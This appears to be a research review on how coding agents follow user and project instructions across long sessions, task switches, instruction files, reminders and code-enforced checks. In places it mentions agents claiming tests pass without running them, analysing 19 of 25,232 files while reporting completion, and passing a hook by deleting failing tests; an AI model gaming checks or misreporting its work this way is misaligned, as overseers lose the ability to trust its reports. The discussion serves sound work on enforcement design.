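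The agent might leave the old name in the test files because it is still obeying the morning's rule. It might also describe the change in bullet points, because it has answered that way all day, and so break the new task's rule. *When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) calls obeying an expired rule "residue" and breaking a current one "omission". A benchmark that only checks the current rules cannot detect residue. The agent may also be unable to tell that the morning's rule has expired, since the user never said how long it would last.

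Explicitly withdrawing a rule does not always stop it from influencing the model. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) describes ReBIND, a method that tracks instructions as users create, replace and withdraw them, partly to test whether withdrawn instructions still have an effect. *StateWise* (2026) reports that the ReBIND work found a measure of this effect rose from 0.01 to 0.40 in an 8-billion-parameter model as the number of constraints grew.

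Old replies can do similar damage. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real chat in which a user asked for code based on UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", referring to another such method. The model wrote correct code when its earlier reply was left out of the context, but when the reply was included, it introduced a bug by copying a setting from the UMAP code.

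### Early tests of task switching

*LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) gave models a short history of one kind of task, with the correct answers filled in, then asked a question of a different kind. The table shows how six earlier exchanges changed accuracy on algebra questions, compared with the same questions asked with no history.

| Earlier task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
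|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing news | -10% | -8% | -19% | -23% |
| Answering questions about tweets | -14% | -8% | -12% | -8% |
| Judging film reviews | +2% | -9% | -13% | +12% |

Most of the changes after a task switch were negative, but some had margins of error of more than 10 points. When the new task was judging film reviews, all but one of the changes were under 3%. Gupta and colleagues expected less similar tasks to interfere more, but found only a weak correlation. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) uses a history of the same task as its baseline, while Gupta and colleagues use an empty history. A drop from a same-task baseline partly reflects the loss of helpful examples, so the empty-history baseline is more useful to someone deciding whether to clear a session.

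A model could avoid interference by noticing that the topic has changed. Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, joined unrelated conversations and asked ten models to identify each change of topic and select the earlier messages that were still relevant. At a change of topic, no earlier messages were relevant. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B still selected at least one at 88% of the changes, while GPT-4o and o3 almost never did. On a second dataset, made up of personal chats, o3 did so at 31% of the changes, or 18% when a phrase announced the new topic. A user who stays in the same session may therefore help by saying that the old task is over. Most models were also worse at detecting changes later in a conversation. The study did not measure whether the models' answers got worse.

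### Switching between unfinished coding tasks

*Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test on recent agents. It used 200 main tasks built from the histories of 19 Python projects, with each task's requirements spread over several requests. In one version of the session, those requests came one after another. In the other, the user kept interrupting with requests from four other unfinished tasks in the same project. Each task had its own copy of the code, so edits to one could not damage another. The agent succeeded only if its final code for the main task passed every hidden test.

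| Model and harness | Uninterrupted | With switching | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode | 46.5% | 31.5% | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 52.5% | 38.0% | 14.5 |
| Kimi K3, KimiCode | 48.0% | 34.5% | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 41.0% | 28.0% | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 53.5% | 41.5% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini CLI | 29.5% | 23.0% | 6.5 |
| GLM-5.3, OpenCode | 49.0% | 43.0% | 6.0 |

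Some agents confused the tasks. When one returned to submit its main task, it planned to collect changes from the other tasks' folders too. Another built a later extension but left an earlier requirement unmet. Switching also increased token use. After the first request, work on the main task alone used 1.4 to 3 times as many tokens as an entire uninterrupted session, probably because the agent kept resending the other tasks' history.

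The gap averaged 8.1 points when the interrupting tasks changed files in the same folders as the main task, and 14.9 points when they did not. This fits Anthropic's advice that closely related work can stay in one session. But the two groups had different main tasks, so the difference may have another cause.

The experiment has other weaknesses. The switched sessions were much longer, so some of the gap could come from length. Agents also had a time limit for each request and only three extensions per session, which they could use up more easily in the switched sessions because those had more requests. Unfinished runs counted as failures. The researchers also chose the main tasks partly based on earlier results, which would have inflated the gap if they favored tasks where switching had already caused failures.

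A second experiment suggests that the shared history caused most of the loss. Chang and colleagues added a filter to OpenCode that showed the model mainly the history of the current task. When the agent switched between tasks, the filter raised DeepSeek's success rate from 31.5% to 42.5%. Adding a running note of each task's goal, constraints, progress and remaining work raised it to 47.0%, about the same as without interruptions. GLM's rate rose from 43.0% to 46.5% with the filter and to 48.5% with the note added. The agents still had to do all the other work, but each task had something close to its own session. The experiment covered only these two models and measured task completion, not compliance with standing instructions.

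### Web agents with a history of other tasks

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a much larger effect in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*. They split each of 56 tasks on live websites into two parts. In one illustration, the agent first looks for hotels near an airport and later for restaurants near "that airport". Between the two parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the context reached 25,000 to 150,000 tokens.

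With nothing inserted, the four models succeeded 40% to 50% of the time. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 had fallen from 44.4% to 2.7%, and o4-mini from 46.2% to 21.2%, so the abstract's claim that success fell below 10% in long contexts does not hold for every model. The table shows how attempts ended overall, excluding a few technical errors.

| Model | Succeeded | Stuck in a loop | Ran out of steps without looping | Stopped too early |
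|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31% | 17% | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 44% | 33% | 7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27% | 21% | 40% | 12% |
| o4-mini | 34% | 43% | 19% | 3% |

Many agents never returned to the right website, and in most of those cases they continued with the last inserted task. For example, an agent that should have been looking for a theme park map might keep searching for restaurants on Yelp.

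Part of the drop may have come from where the agents started. The researchers opened the browser on the last page of the last inserted task, so these agents first had to find their way back, while agents with no inserted tasks did not. Clearing the session would not have solved the problem, because the second request makes no sense without the first. The agent would have needed a note naming the airport. Results did improve modestly at 150,000 tokens for three of the models when the agent first summarized the relevant history.

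### One task spread over several messages

People often cite *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) as a reason to start new sessions. Its experiments split a single task over several messages. In one, the user asks how long a boy needs to make enough snowballs for a fight, then adds, in separate messages, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

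In more than 200,000 simulated conversations covering 15 models and six kinds of task, models performed 39% worse on average when a task was split across several messages than when they got it all at once. Their best results fell by 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models tended to answer too early, guess at missing facts and then build on their own wrong answers. With all the pieces listed in one message, performance was 95% of the original, so splitting up the wording was not the main problem.

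This is only indirect evidence about unrelated tasks, since the model doesn't have to guess anything when the user describes a new task in full. In a small extra test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translated a document they received a few sentences at a time, and their scores did not fall. Several rounds of work in one conversation may therefore do little harm if the model can do each part separately.

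GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the facts arrived one by one, and 76.6% when the user then restated them all in the same conversation. It scored 90.9% when it got the same list in an empty conversation, so the old conversation lowered its score by about 14 points even after a full restatement. Laban and Hayashi recommend asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said and taking the result to a new conversation. Lyu and colleagues found on one task that a fresh start can also help with stalled coding work.

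Later studies found similar drops. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found losses of 14 to 22 points in five models. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the effect on questions that require combining several facts, both with and without a search tool. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) also had users revise their requests or switch to different ones, and accuracy fell by up to about 30% relative to a single message.

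Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the model misunderstands what the user wants rather than losing ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) shrank the gap in *Found in Conversation* by training small models to reach 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

### Continue, rewind, clear, compact or delegate

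Anthropic's April post describes five options for what to do at the end of each turn. The first two columns below summarize its advice, and the third follows from how each option works.

| Situation | Option | Rules the user typed in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, and the history is still useful | Continue | Stay in the context |
| The agent tried a wrong approach | Rewind to an earlier message | Disappear if the user typed them after that message |
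| Same task, but the history is full of old debugging | Compact, with a hint about what to keep | Survive only if the summary includes them |
| A new task | Clear | Disappear unless the user restates them |
| A step whose output nobody will need again | Delegate to a subagent | Stay with the main agent, but reach the subagent only through the brief |

Rewinding removes a failed attempt while keeping the useful work that came before it. If the agent has read five files and then tried an approach that failed, the user can return to the point just after the reading and say which approach to avoid. Anthropic's best-practices guide recommends clearing the session after two failed corrections of the same problem. It says a clean session with a better prompt "almost always" does better, but gives no figures. The GPT-4o comparison supports the same conclusion.

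Compaction works poorly when the task changes, because the model may write the summary without information about the next task. In Anthropic's example, a long debugging session is compacted, and the user then asks the agent to fix "that other warning" from a different file. The summary may have left the warning out.

The guide also warns against a "kitchen sink session", in which the user starts one task, asks about something unrelated and then goes back to the first. Chang and colleagues tested a similar pattern. The guide recommends clearing the context between unrelated tasks, but a user who plans to return to the first task can keep a separate named session for each and resume either one later. For a quick side question, Claude Code's "/btw" command keeps the answer out of the conversation history.

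### What a fresh session costs

A new session has to reread any files it needs. The table estimates the cost of taking on another task after a session has reached 100,000 tokens, at the GPT-5.6 Sol prices used earlier for the payments search. A fresh session starts with 8,000 tokens. The estimate excludes the new task's own text, which costs about the same either way.

| Choice | Five more steps | 40 more steps |
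|---|---|---|
| Continue | $0.20 | $1.60 |
| Start fresh without rereading anything | $0.05 | $0.16 |
| Start fresh and reread 45,000 tokens of files | $0.32 | $1.06 |

Continuing the same session is cheaper for a short follow-up that needs the same files. For longer work, a new session costs less even though the agent has to reread the files, but the user has to wait while it does. Both comparisons assume that the provider still has the old history cached.

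In a new session, the user also has to restate decisions, or the agent may retry an approach that has already failed. In Huang and colleagues' study of real chats, removing all the earlier messages made replies substantially worse, even though 36.4% of the users' messages could be answered on their own. But keeping the users' messages and replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked at least as well as the full history, according to a GPT-5 judge, so a short note can replace much of a long conversation.

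### A handoff that carries the rules

If the user in the first example stopped halfway through the renaming, a handoff to a new session might read:

> The goal is to rename getUser to fetchUser throughout the project. The source files are done, but the tests and the user guide are not. Keep getUser as an alias until version 3, because two customers still use it. Don't use search-and-replace, which also changed the log messages. The user gave two rules: "Do not delete anything until I confirm" applies to all work on this project, and "Describe the change in full paragraphs" applies only to this task. Before finishing, run all the tests and search for remaining uses of the old name.

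The handoff quotes each rule word for word and gives its scope. It leaves out "don't touch the test files" because that rule has expired, and mentioning it could lead the new agent to follow it.

Yang's experiments give some support for listing the rules in force. In conversations where users kept adding and replacing rules, the share of turns on which Qwen3-32B followed every current rule fell by 32.5 percentage points over 30 turns. After Yang trained the model to begin its reasoning with a list of the rules and whether each still applied, the share fell by only 3 points. The training also rewarded the model for following the rules, so the list may not account for all of the improvement.

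The other parts of the handoff resemble notes that helped agents in experiments. In *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), a model trained to manage an agent's context often kept a note of requirements, unresolved constraints, useful evidence and rejected options, although nobody had told it what to record. The notes in Chang and colleagues' experiment also kept the user's requirements separate from the agent's own claims. Without that separation, if the old agent wrote "all tests pass" without running them, a new agent may take the claim as fact and not check.

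The old agent can draft the handoff, but it may drop a rule, as summarizing models often did in the compaction experiments. Before clearing the conversation, the user should check the list against it and delete anything out of date, since Zhu and Yuan found that models usually enforced old rules that were still on a list. A rule that appears in every handoff belongs in an instruction file.

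## Where should instructions be placed so that they are followed?

A rule that applies to all work on a project belongs in the root instruction file, which the harness loads in every session. If a program can check the rule, a program should also enforce it. In the largest experiment on placement, neither the file's length nor the rule's position in it detectably affected compliance, and a later study suggests that wording matters more. Anthropic recommends moving some rules into files that load only where they apply, but nobody seems to have tested whether agents follow rules better there.

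### When each kind of instruction reaches the model

| Place | When it enters the context | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | With every request | The model may ignore it, and subagents get a different one |
| Root instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | At the start of every session | The model may ignore it |
| Nested or path-specific file | When the agent opens a matching file | The agent may act without opening one |
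| Skill | A short description at the start, the rest on demand | The agent may not load it |
| Reminder | When the harness inserts it, often just before a decision | The harness may miss the right moment |
| Check run by code | As an error message, if the agent breaks the rule | It covers only what a program can detect |

In Claude Code, a path-specific rule is a file that starts with a list of path patterns. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the rule loads when the agent reads, writes or edits a matching file, or displays one with a simple command such as "cat". The handbook's example is a rule against editing anything in a folder called "sources". By that description, the rule would not load if an agent deleted the whole folder with one shell command.

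Path-specific rules can also fail because of small mistakes. If the harness cannot parse a rule's header, it loads the rule in every session. If a file that loads on demand exceeds 40,000 characters (the limit for a 200,000-token window), the agent gets only the beginning and a note to read the rest. If a user's personal rules conflict with the project's, neither set takes priority, so Claude may follow either.

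Few instruction files are near that limit. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of such files, reports a median of 818 words of instructions per project and a 90th percentile of 3,010. That is roughly 1,100 and 4,000 tokens, or 0.5% and 2% of a 200,000-token window. Shortening a typical file therefore frees very little space, so any benefit must come from something else, such as giving the agent fewer rules to follow.

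### 1,650 sessions with one rule

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (Damon McMillan, May 2026) tested whether Claude Code agents followed an instruction to begin every function they wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked", supposedly for an internal audit system. The study checked 16,050 functions from 1,650 sessions. Without the instruction, none of 1,669 functions had the comment, so any agent that added it was following the instruction.

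Each session had one of five programming tasks, and most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the share of functions that had the comment.

| What varied | Compliance | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|
| File length: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% | Bayes factor 0.096 |
| Contradictory rule in a second file: absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% | Bayes factor 0.053 |
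| Position in a 250-line file: line 2, 63, 128, 187 or 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% | p = 0.83 |
| Splitting: one file, two files, or two plus nested files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% | p = 0.19 |

The four results differ in strength. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit two hypotheses, here that a variable has an effect and that it has none. The factor for length is 0.096, which means the data were about ten times more likely if length has no effect. For the contradictory rule, they were about 19 times more likely if it has no effect. Both are evidence of little or no effect within the tested range, but the figure for length applies only to a steady rise or fall with file size, not to other patterns.

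The experiment did not detect an effect of position or splitting, but one may exist. Compliance was 5.9 percentage points lower with the rule on the last line than near the top, with a margin of error of about 5.9 points either way, so the true drop could be anything from zero to about 12 points. The 6-point drop with nested files is similarly uncertain. McMillan's claim that the design rules out effects larger than about 6 points is therefore too optimistic.

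The results are evidence against Anthropic's warning that files over 200 lines reduce adherence, at least up to 500 lines and for this rule. They are weak evidence about how a full context window affects adherence, because even 250 lines come to only two or three thousand tokens. They also don't test path-specific rules, because the "@tracked" rule stayed in the root file throughout and the nested files held other conventions.

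The contradictory rule also didn't mention "@tracked". It banned comments inside functions unless they were documentation, so an agent could reasonably have treated the specific instruction as an exception to the general one.

### Compliance fell as the agent wrote more code

The largest effect was one that McMillan had not planned to study. With each further function in a session, the odds that the agent added the comment fell by 5.6% on average. Odds are the probability of compliance divided by the probability of a violation, so 80% compliance means odds of 4 to 1. After 15 more functions, the odds would be

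$$4 \times 0.944^{15} \approx 1.69$$

which corresponds to compliance of about 63%. The average hides large differences between tasks. The last column below applies each task's own rate to the same starting point of 80%.

| Task | Average compliance | Change in odds per function | From 80%, after 15 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a login system | 72.7% | +0.5% (not significant) | 81% |
| Restructure a sidebar | 45.1% | -4.5% | 67% |
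| Build an analytics dashboard | 71.3% | -16.9% | 20% |

The two smallest tasks, which took about one function each, had compliance of 83% and 84%.

Even within a task, the decline was uneven. When agents left out the comment, they typically first did so at the fourth function, but they still added it to 55% of the functions after that. In the dashboard task, compliance also varied with the kind of code. It fell from 98% for the first three functions to 14% from the 16th onward in component files (reusable pieces of the interface), but stayed high in files for whole pages and layouts.

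This analysis was exploratory, so it needs a replication designed to test it. The context grew as the agent wrote more functions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of context length from that of the number of functions written. The rule was also trivial, and an agent might follow a rule more reliably if it obviously mattered. Compliance depended on the model and the project. With the same file, Opus 4.6 added the comment to 54.9% of functions, compared with 67.7% for Sonnet 4.6, and Sonnet's rate dropped to 56.7% in a larger codebase.

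### Wording

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tested a Python version of the same rule on newer models. They added the rule, in four wordings, as the last line of real instruction files for 86 tasks from ten projects. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 ran in Claude Code, and the two open models ran in a harness called qwen-code. A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent changed had the comment, so these figures are not comparable with McMillan's.

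| Wording | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment…" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| The same, plus a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| "If you add or modify a Python function, add the comment…" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment…" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

For Sonnet 5, the best wording beat the worst by 54 points, far more than any difference McMillan found from moving the rule. The conditional version did worse than the direct one in all three models where wording had a significant effect. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional rule is easier to overlook because the agent first has to judge whether the condition applies. Giving a reason helped gpt-oss-120b, hurt Sonnet 5 and made no difference to Opus 5.

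The study tested only one sentence per style, so it cannot show that conditional rules or explanations do worse in general. The "never… without" version is also a roundabout way to ask for a comment, and agents may respond quite differently to a plain ban. Still, *Decision Context* (2026), a study of how agents use remembered guidance, also found that bare directives worked best on every model it tested. A direct command is a sensible default that developers can easily test.

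### Do instruction files help agents finish tasks?

An agent can follow an instruction file closely without completing more tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written instruction files. The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Agent-generated files lowered it by about 2 points on these tasks and by 0.5 points on 300 tasks from other projects, neither significantly. They also raised costs by 20% or more.

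The agents seemed to follow the files. When a file was present, they ran more tests and explored more of the code, which explains much of the added cost. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Part of that gap may be because projects that mention uv are the ones that use it. Gloaguen and colleagues still conclude that poor instruction-following was not why success did not improve.

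In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) compared three conditions in 288 runs: no instructions, the full AGENTS.md in every session, and files the agent could read when it needed them.

| Condition | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Always loaded | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Read on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of the differences in success was significant, but the study was small, with 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex. Khatri estimates that an experiment of this size would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. A better reason to expect little effect is that agents mostly failed because they wrote the wrong code, not because they lacked a fact about the project that an instruction file could have supplied.

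Following a rule can lower the measured success rate. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents a 278-word rules file and had them extend small web services. The file required them to add idempotency keys (identifiers that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice) and to do exactly what the task specified, but these two rules conflicted on these tasks. Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, added the keys, and its pass rate on the hidden tests was 67.7% with the rules file, compared with 99.0% without it. The other three agents, including Claude Code with Opus 5.5, followed the task instead, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

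The hidden tests counted the task's version as correct. A maintainer who wanted idempotency keys would have preferred Codex's work, so the lower score reflects a contradiction in the file more than a failure to follow it. Each setup ran only once, and Codex might resolve the conflict differently another time. Even so, checking a file for contradictions takes little effort, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that developers measure and maintain instruction files as they would any other configuration.

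### Rules the agent has to find

Placement matters much more when one of the options is a file the harness doesn't load. Open-source projects often keep their rules for AI-written contributions in a guide for human contributors. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents bugs to fix in 49 such projects. The agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 runs.

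The table shows how often agents obeyed rules requiring them to disclose that an AI had written the code.

| How the agent could learn of the rule | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By finding it in the project | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| From a sentence in AGENTS.md saying that a policy exists | 14% | 31% | 60% | 37% |
| From the rule itself, quoted in AGENTS.md | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |

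Quoting the rule in AGENTS.md made a large difference for three of the four agents, more than pointing to the policy did. Each figure comes from about 30 runs, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. Quoting made almost no difference for rules that required the agent to run certain checks. GPT-5.5 ran these checks about 90% of the time with or without the quote, and GPT-5.3-Codex almost never ran them.

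Bans on AI contributions had almost no effect wherever they were placed. With the ban quoted in AGENTS.md, GPT-5.5 declined to contribute in 3 of 30 runs, and the other agents never declined. Because the user had asked for the fix, obeying the ban meant refusing the request. The result is therefore evidence about which instruction agents follow when two conflict, and it doesn't show that agents forget bans.

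A path-specific file falls between the root file and a guide that the agent has to find. Its rules enter the context close to when the agent needs them, and unrelated rules stay out. But they enter only if the agent does something that triggers them.

The closest thing to a test comes from one project in Khatri's study, where the file available on demand had the same content as AGENTS.md, including a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per session without the warning, 2.44 times when the warning was always loaded, and 1.67 times when the agent could read it on demand. The result is encouraging, but it rests on four tasks and could be chance (p = 0.25). The agent was also prompted to consult the file, whereas a path-specific rule loads automatically.

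Researchers have also built systems that choose which rules to show. *TellOnce* (2026) selects rules at the start of each user turn according to the task and each rule's scope, but it also checks the agent's work with code, so its results cannot isolate the effect of scoping. *Decision Context* recommends selecting again between tool calls, because other rules may become relevant as the agent works. It also warns that showing a rule where it doesn't fit can make good work worse. A direct test would compare the same rule in a root file and in a path-specific file, counting how often it loads and how often the agent follows it.

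### Are fewer rules followed better?

If an agent follows rule *i* with probability $p_i$ and the rules are independent, the probability that it follows all *n* of them is

$$P(\text{all rules followed}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

If an agent follows each of ten rules 98% of the time, it follows all ten about 82% of the time. With five rules, the figure rises to about 90%, but only because there are fewer rules to break, since the agent still follows each remaining rule 98% of the time.

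The formula's assumption that failures are independent is questionable, because failures can cluster in the same difficult tasks, as they seemed to for Opus 4.5 in OctoBench. Clustering makes perfect compliance more common than the formula predicts. If an agent follows each of ten rules 98% of the time, its chance of following all ten is between 80%, if no two failures coincide, and 98%, if they always do. The formula's 82% is therefore close to the worst case.

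Adding rules can lower compliance with each one. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a limit on line length 99% of the time when it was the only style rule, and Claude 3.5 did so 97% of the time. With five other rules in the prompt, the rates fell to 20% and 2%. Multiplying the rates from separate tests of each rule would not have predicted these drops.

Both models are long out of date, as are the 20 tested in IFScale, a 2025 benchmark that asked models to include between 10 and 500 keywords in their writing. According to Eliav's summary, the strongest models' compliance held steady up to a certain number of rules and then declined more sharply. In Eliav's own 2026 tests, when given 80 rules, no model followed all of them in any response. Results for models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra do not seem to have been published, so it is unclear how many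 rules they can handle before compliance starts to fall.

Compliance with the one rule McMillan measured did not fall in longer files, which probably contained more rules as well as more text. Rules about other parts of a project may do little harm if the agent doesn't have to apply them. Twenty rules about the same function could be much harder to follow than twenty rules about twenty different folders. If so, scoping matters most for rules that the agent would otherwise have to apply together in the same piece of work.

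### Reminders

Reminders, which repeat an instruction late in the context, helped in Zhu and Yuan's chats and after compaction. Gamage proposed intervals for repeating instructions in long sessions but did not test those intervals.

The largest reported gains come from *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Avni Mittal, 2026). Three models had to obey a formatting rule, such as writing everything in capitals, while also answering other questions. When five maths problems were added to the prompt, the models followed the rule in 67% to 72% of responses. This rose to 93% to 100% when the prompt set out the rule under a heading and ended with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above".

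The comparison overstates the reminder's effect. The version with the reminder also made the rule more prominent and dropped the original writing task, so the models had less to do. The tests also used single prompts to older models, with no long session between the rule and the reminder.

The models Mittal tested failed in different ways from those Gamage emphasized. They almost always avoided forbidden words but had more trouble with rules about the end of a response, such as a required closing phrase, where DeepSeek's compliance dropped by 50 points. A developer should therefore find out which rules an agent stops following before deciding what to repeat.

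Timing may matter as much as repetition. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness called OpenDev that adds a short reminder just before the agent is likely to go wrong. For example, if the agent is about to declare the job finished with items left on its to-do list, OpenDev reminds it to complete them. The paper reports that agents obeyed these reminders more often when they arrived as user messages than as system messages, but it gives no figures.

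In Claude Code, developers can do something similar with a hook, a script that the harness runs at a fixed point such as before a tool call. McMillan recommends hooks for repeating rules in long sessions but did not test them in the study. A hook adds fewer tokens than repeating the whole instruction file every few turns, and it puts the relevant rule next to the action it concerns.

### When code should enforce the rule

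A written rule works only if the model follows it, but software can enforce some rules directly. A linter can reject code that breaks a style rule, a hook can run the tests before a commit, and a permission check can block a command or ask the user first. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, when agents had skipped required checks, one message from a checker naming the broken rule led them to run the checks in 90% to 100% of cases. Telling agents to withdraw a banned contribution worked at most 23% of the time, so the researchers recommend enforcing such bans outside the agent.

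*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) automatically turns instruction files into checks. For example, if the rule is never to use "npm run compile", the system intercepts that command and returns an error containing the rule and the approved alternative, which reminds the agent of the rule just as it tries to break it. On 300 coding tasks, agents complied with 88.3% of the constraints under this system, compared with 67.0% with written instructions alone, and the checks did not reduce the quality of their fixes.

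In *StateGate*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) propose four questions for deciding which rules suit this treatment. The table applies simplified versions to three instructions.

| Question | "Run the tests before every commit" | "Do not delete anything until I confirm" | "Keep explanations friendly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a program tell whether the agent complied? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is there evidence besides the agent's word? | The test results | The user's recorded approval | No |
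| Is there a definite point at which to check? | Before the commit | Before the deletion | No |
| Does the check cover the whole meaning? | Yes | Mostly | No |

If any answer is no, the written rule should stay. For the deletion rule, a permission check can block the command, but the agent still needs the written instruction to propose deletions and wait.

Huang and colleagues also argue mathematically that checks remain reliable in long contexts while written rules do not. For *m* written rules and a context of length *C*, they multiply the probabilities $q_i(C)$ that the agent responds to each rule. For *m* checks that each fail with probability $\delta$, they get

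$$P(\text{all checks work}) = (1-\delta)^m$$

which does not depend on *C*. The conclusion about written rules rests on two assumptions: that the rules are independent, and that every $q_i(C)$ falls toward zero as the context grows. The paper does not measure that fall, and some models, such as Gemma 4 in Gamage's tests, showed no sign of one at the lengths tested. Nor are checks perfect. With a 1% failure rate each, 20 checks would all work only about 82% of the time.

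A check also guarantees only what it measures. StateGate was tested on a single security audit with a hidden flaw. One competing system required the agent to complete each stage but relied on the agent's account of its work. That agent extracted 25,232 source files, analyzed 19 of them and missed the flaw. StateGate checked the files themselves, and its agent analyzed all 178 files it had extracted and found the flaw. Similarly, a hook that only requires the tests to pass would accept a commit in which the agent had deleted the failing ones.

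For actions that could do serious damage, the check should be somewhere the agent cannot change it. Dhuri put a filter between the agents and a simulated service. With the filter in place, agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, and the filter blocked them all. Without it, such requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the agents in the runs without the filter never had the rules file, so the experiment cannot show whether the file alone would have prevented those requests.

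Permission checks can also conflict with each other. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that a harness apply its bans before any other permission setting and never let a later step override them. Otherwise, an old "always allow" setting could override a newer ban.

Agents may be least likely to follow the rules that code cannot check. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited an agent that led people through reflective conversations. The agent followed only rules that a program could grade, and none of the rules about its manner, such as not being overly agreeable. It also broke some of the gradable rules. Early in a session, 82% of its replies were within the length limit, but only 62% were after the fifteenth turn. A program could have cut or rejected the long replies, but a person would have had to read the conversations to notice that the agent was too agreeable.
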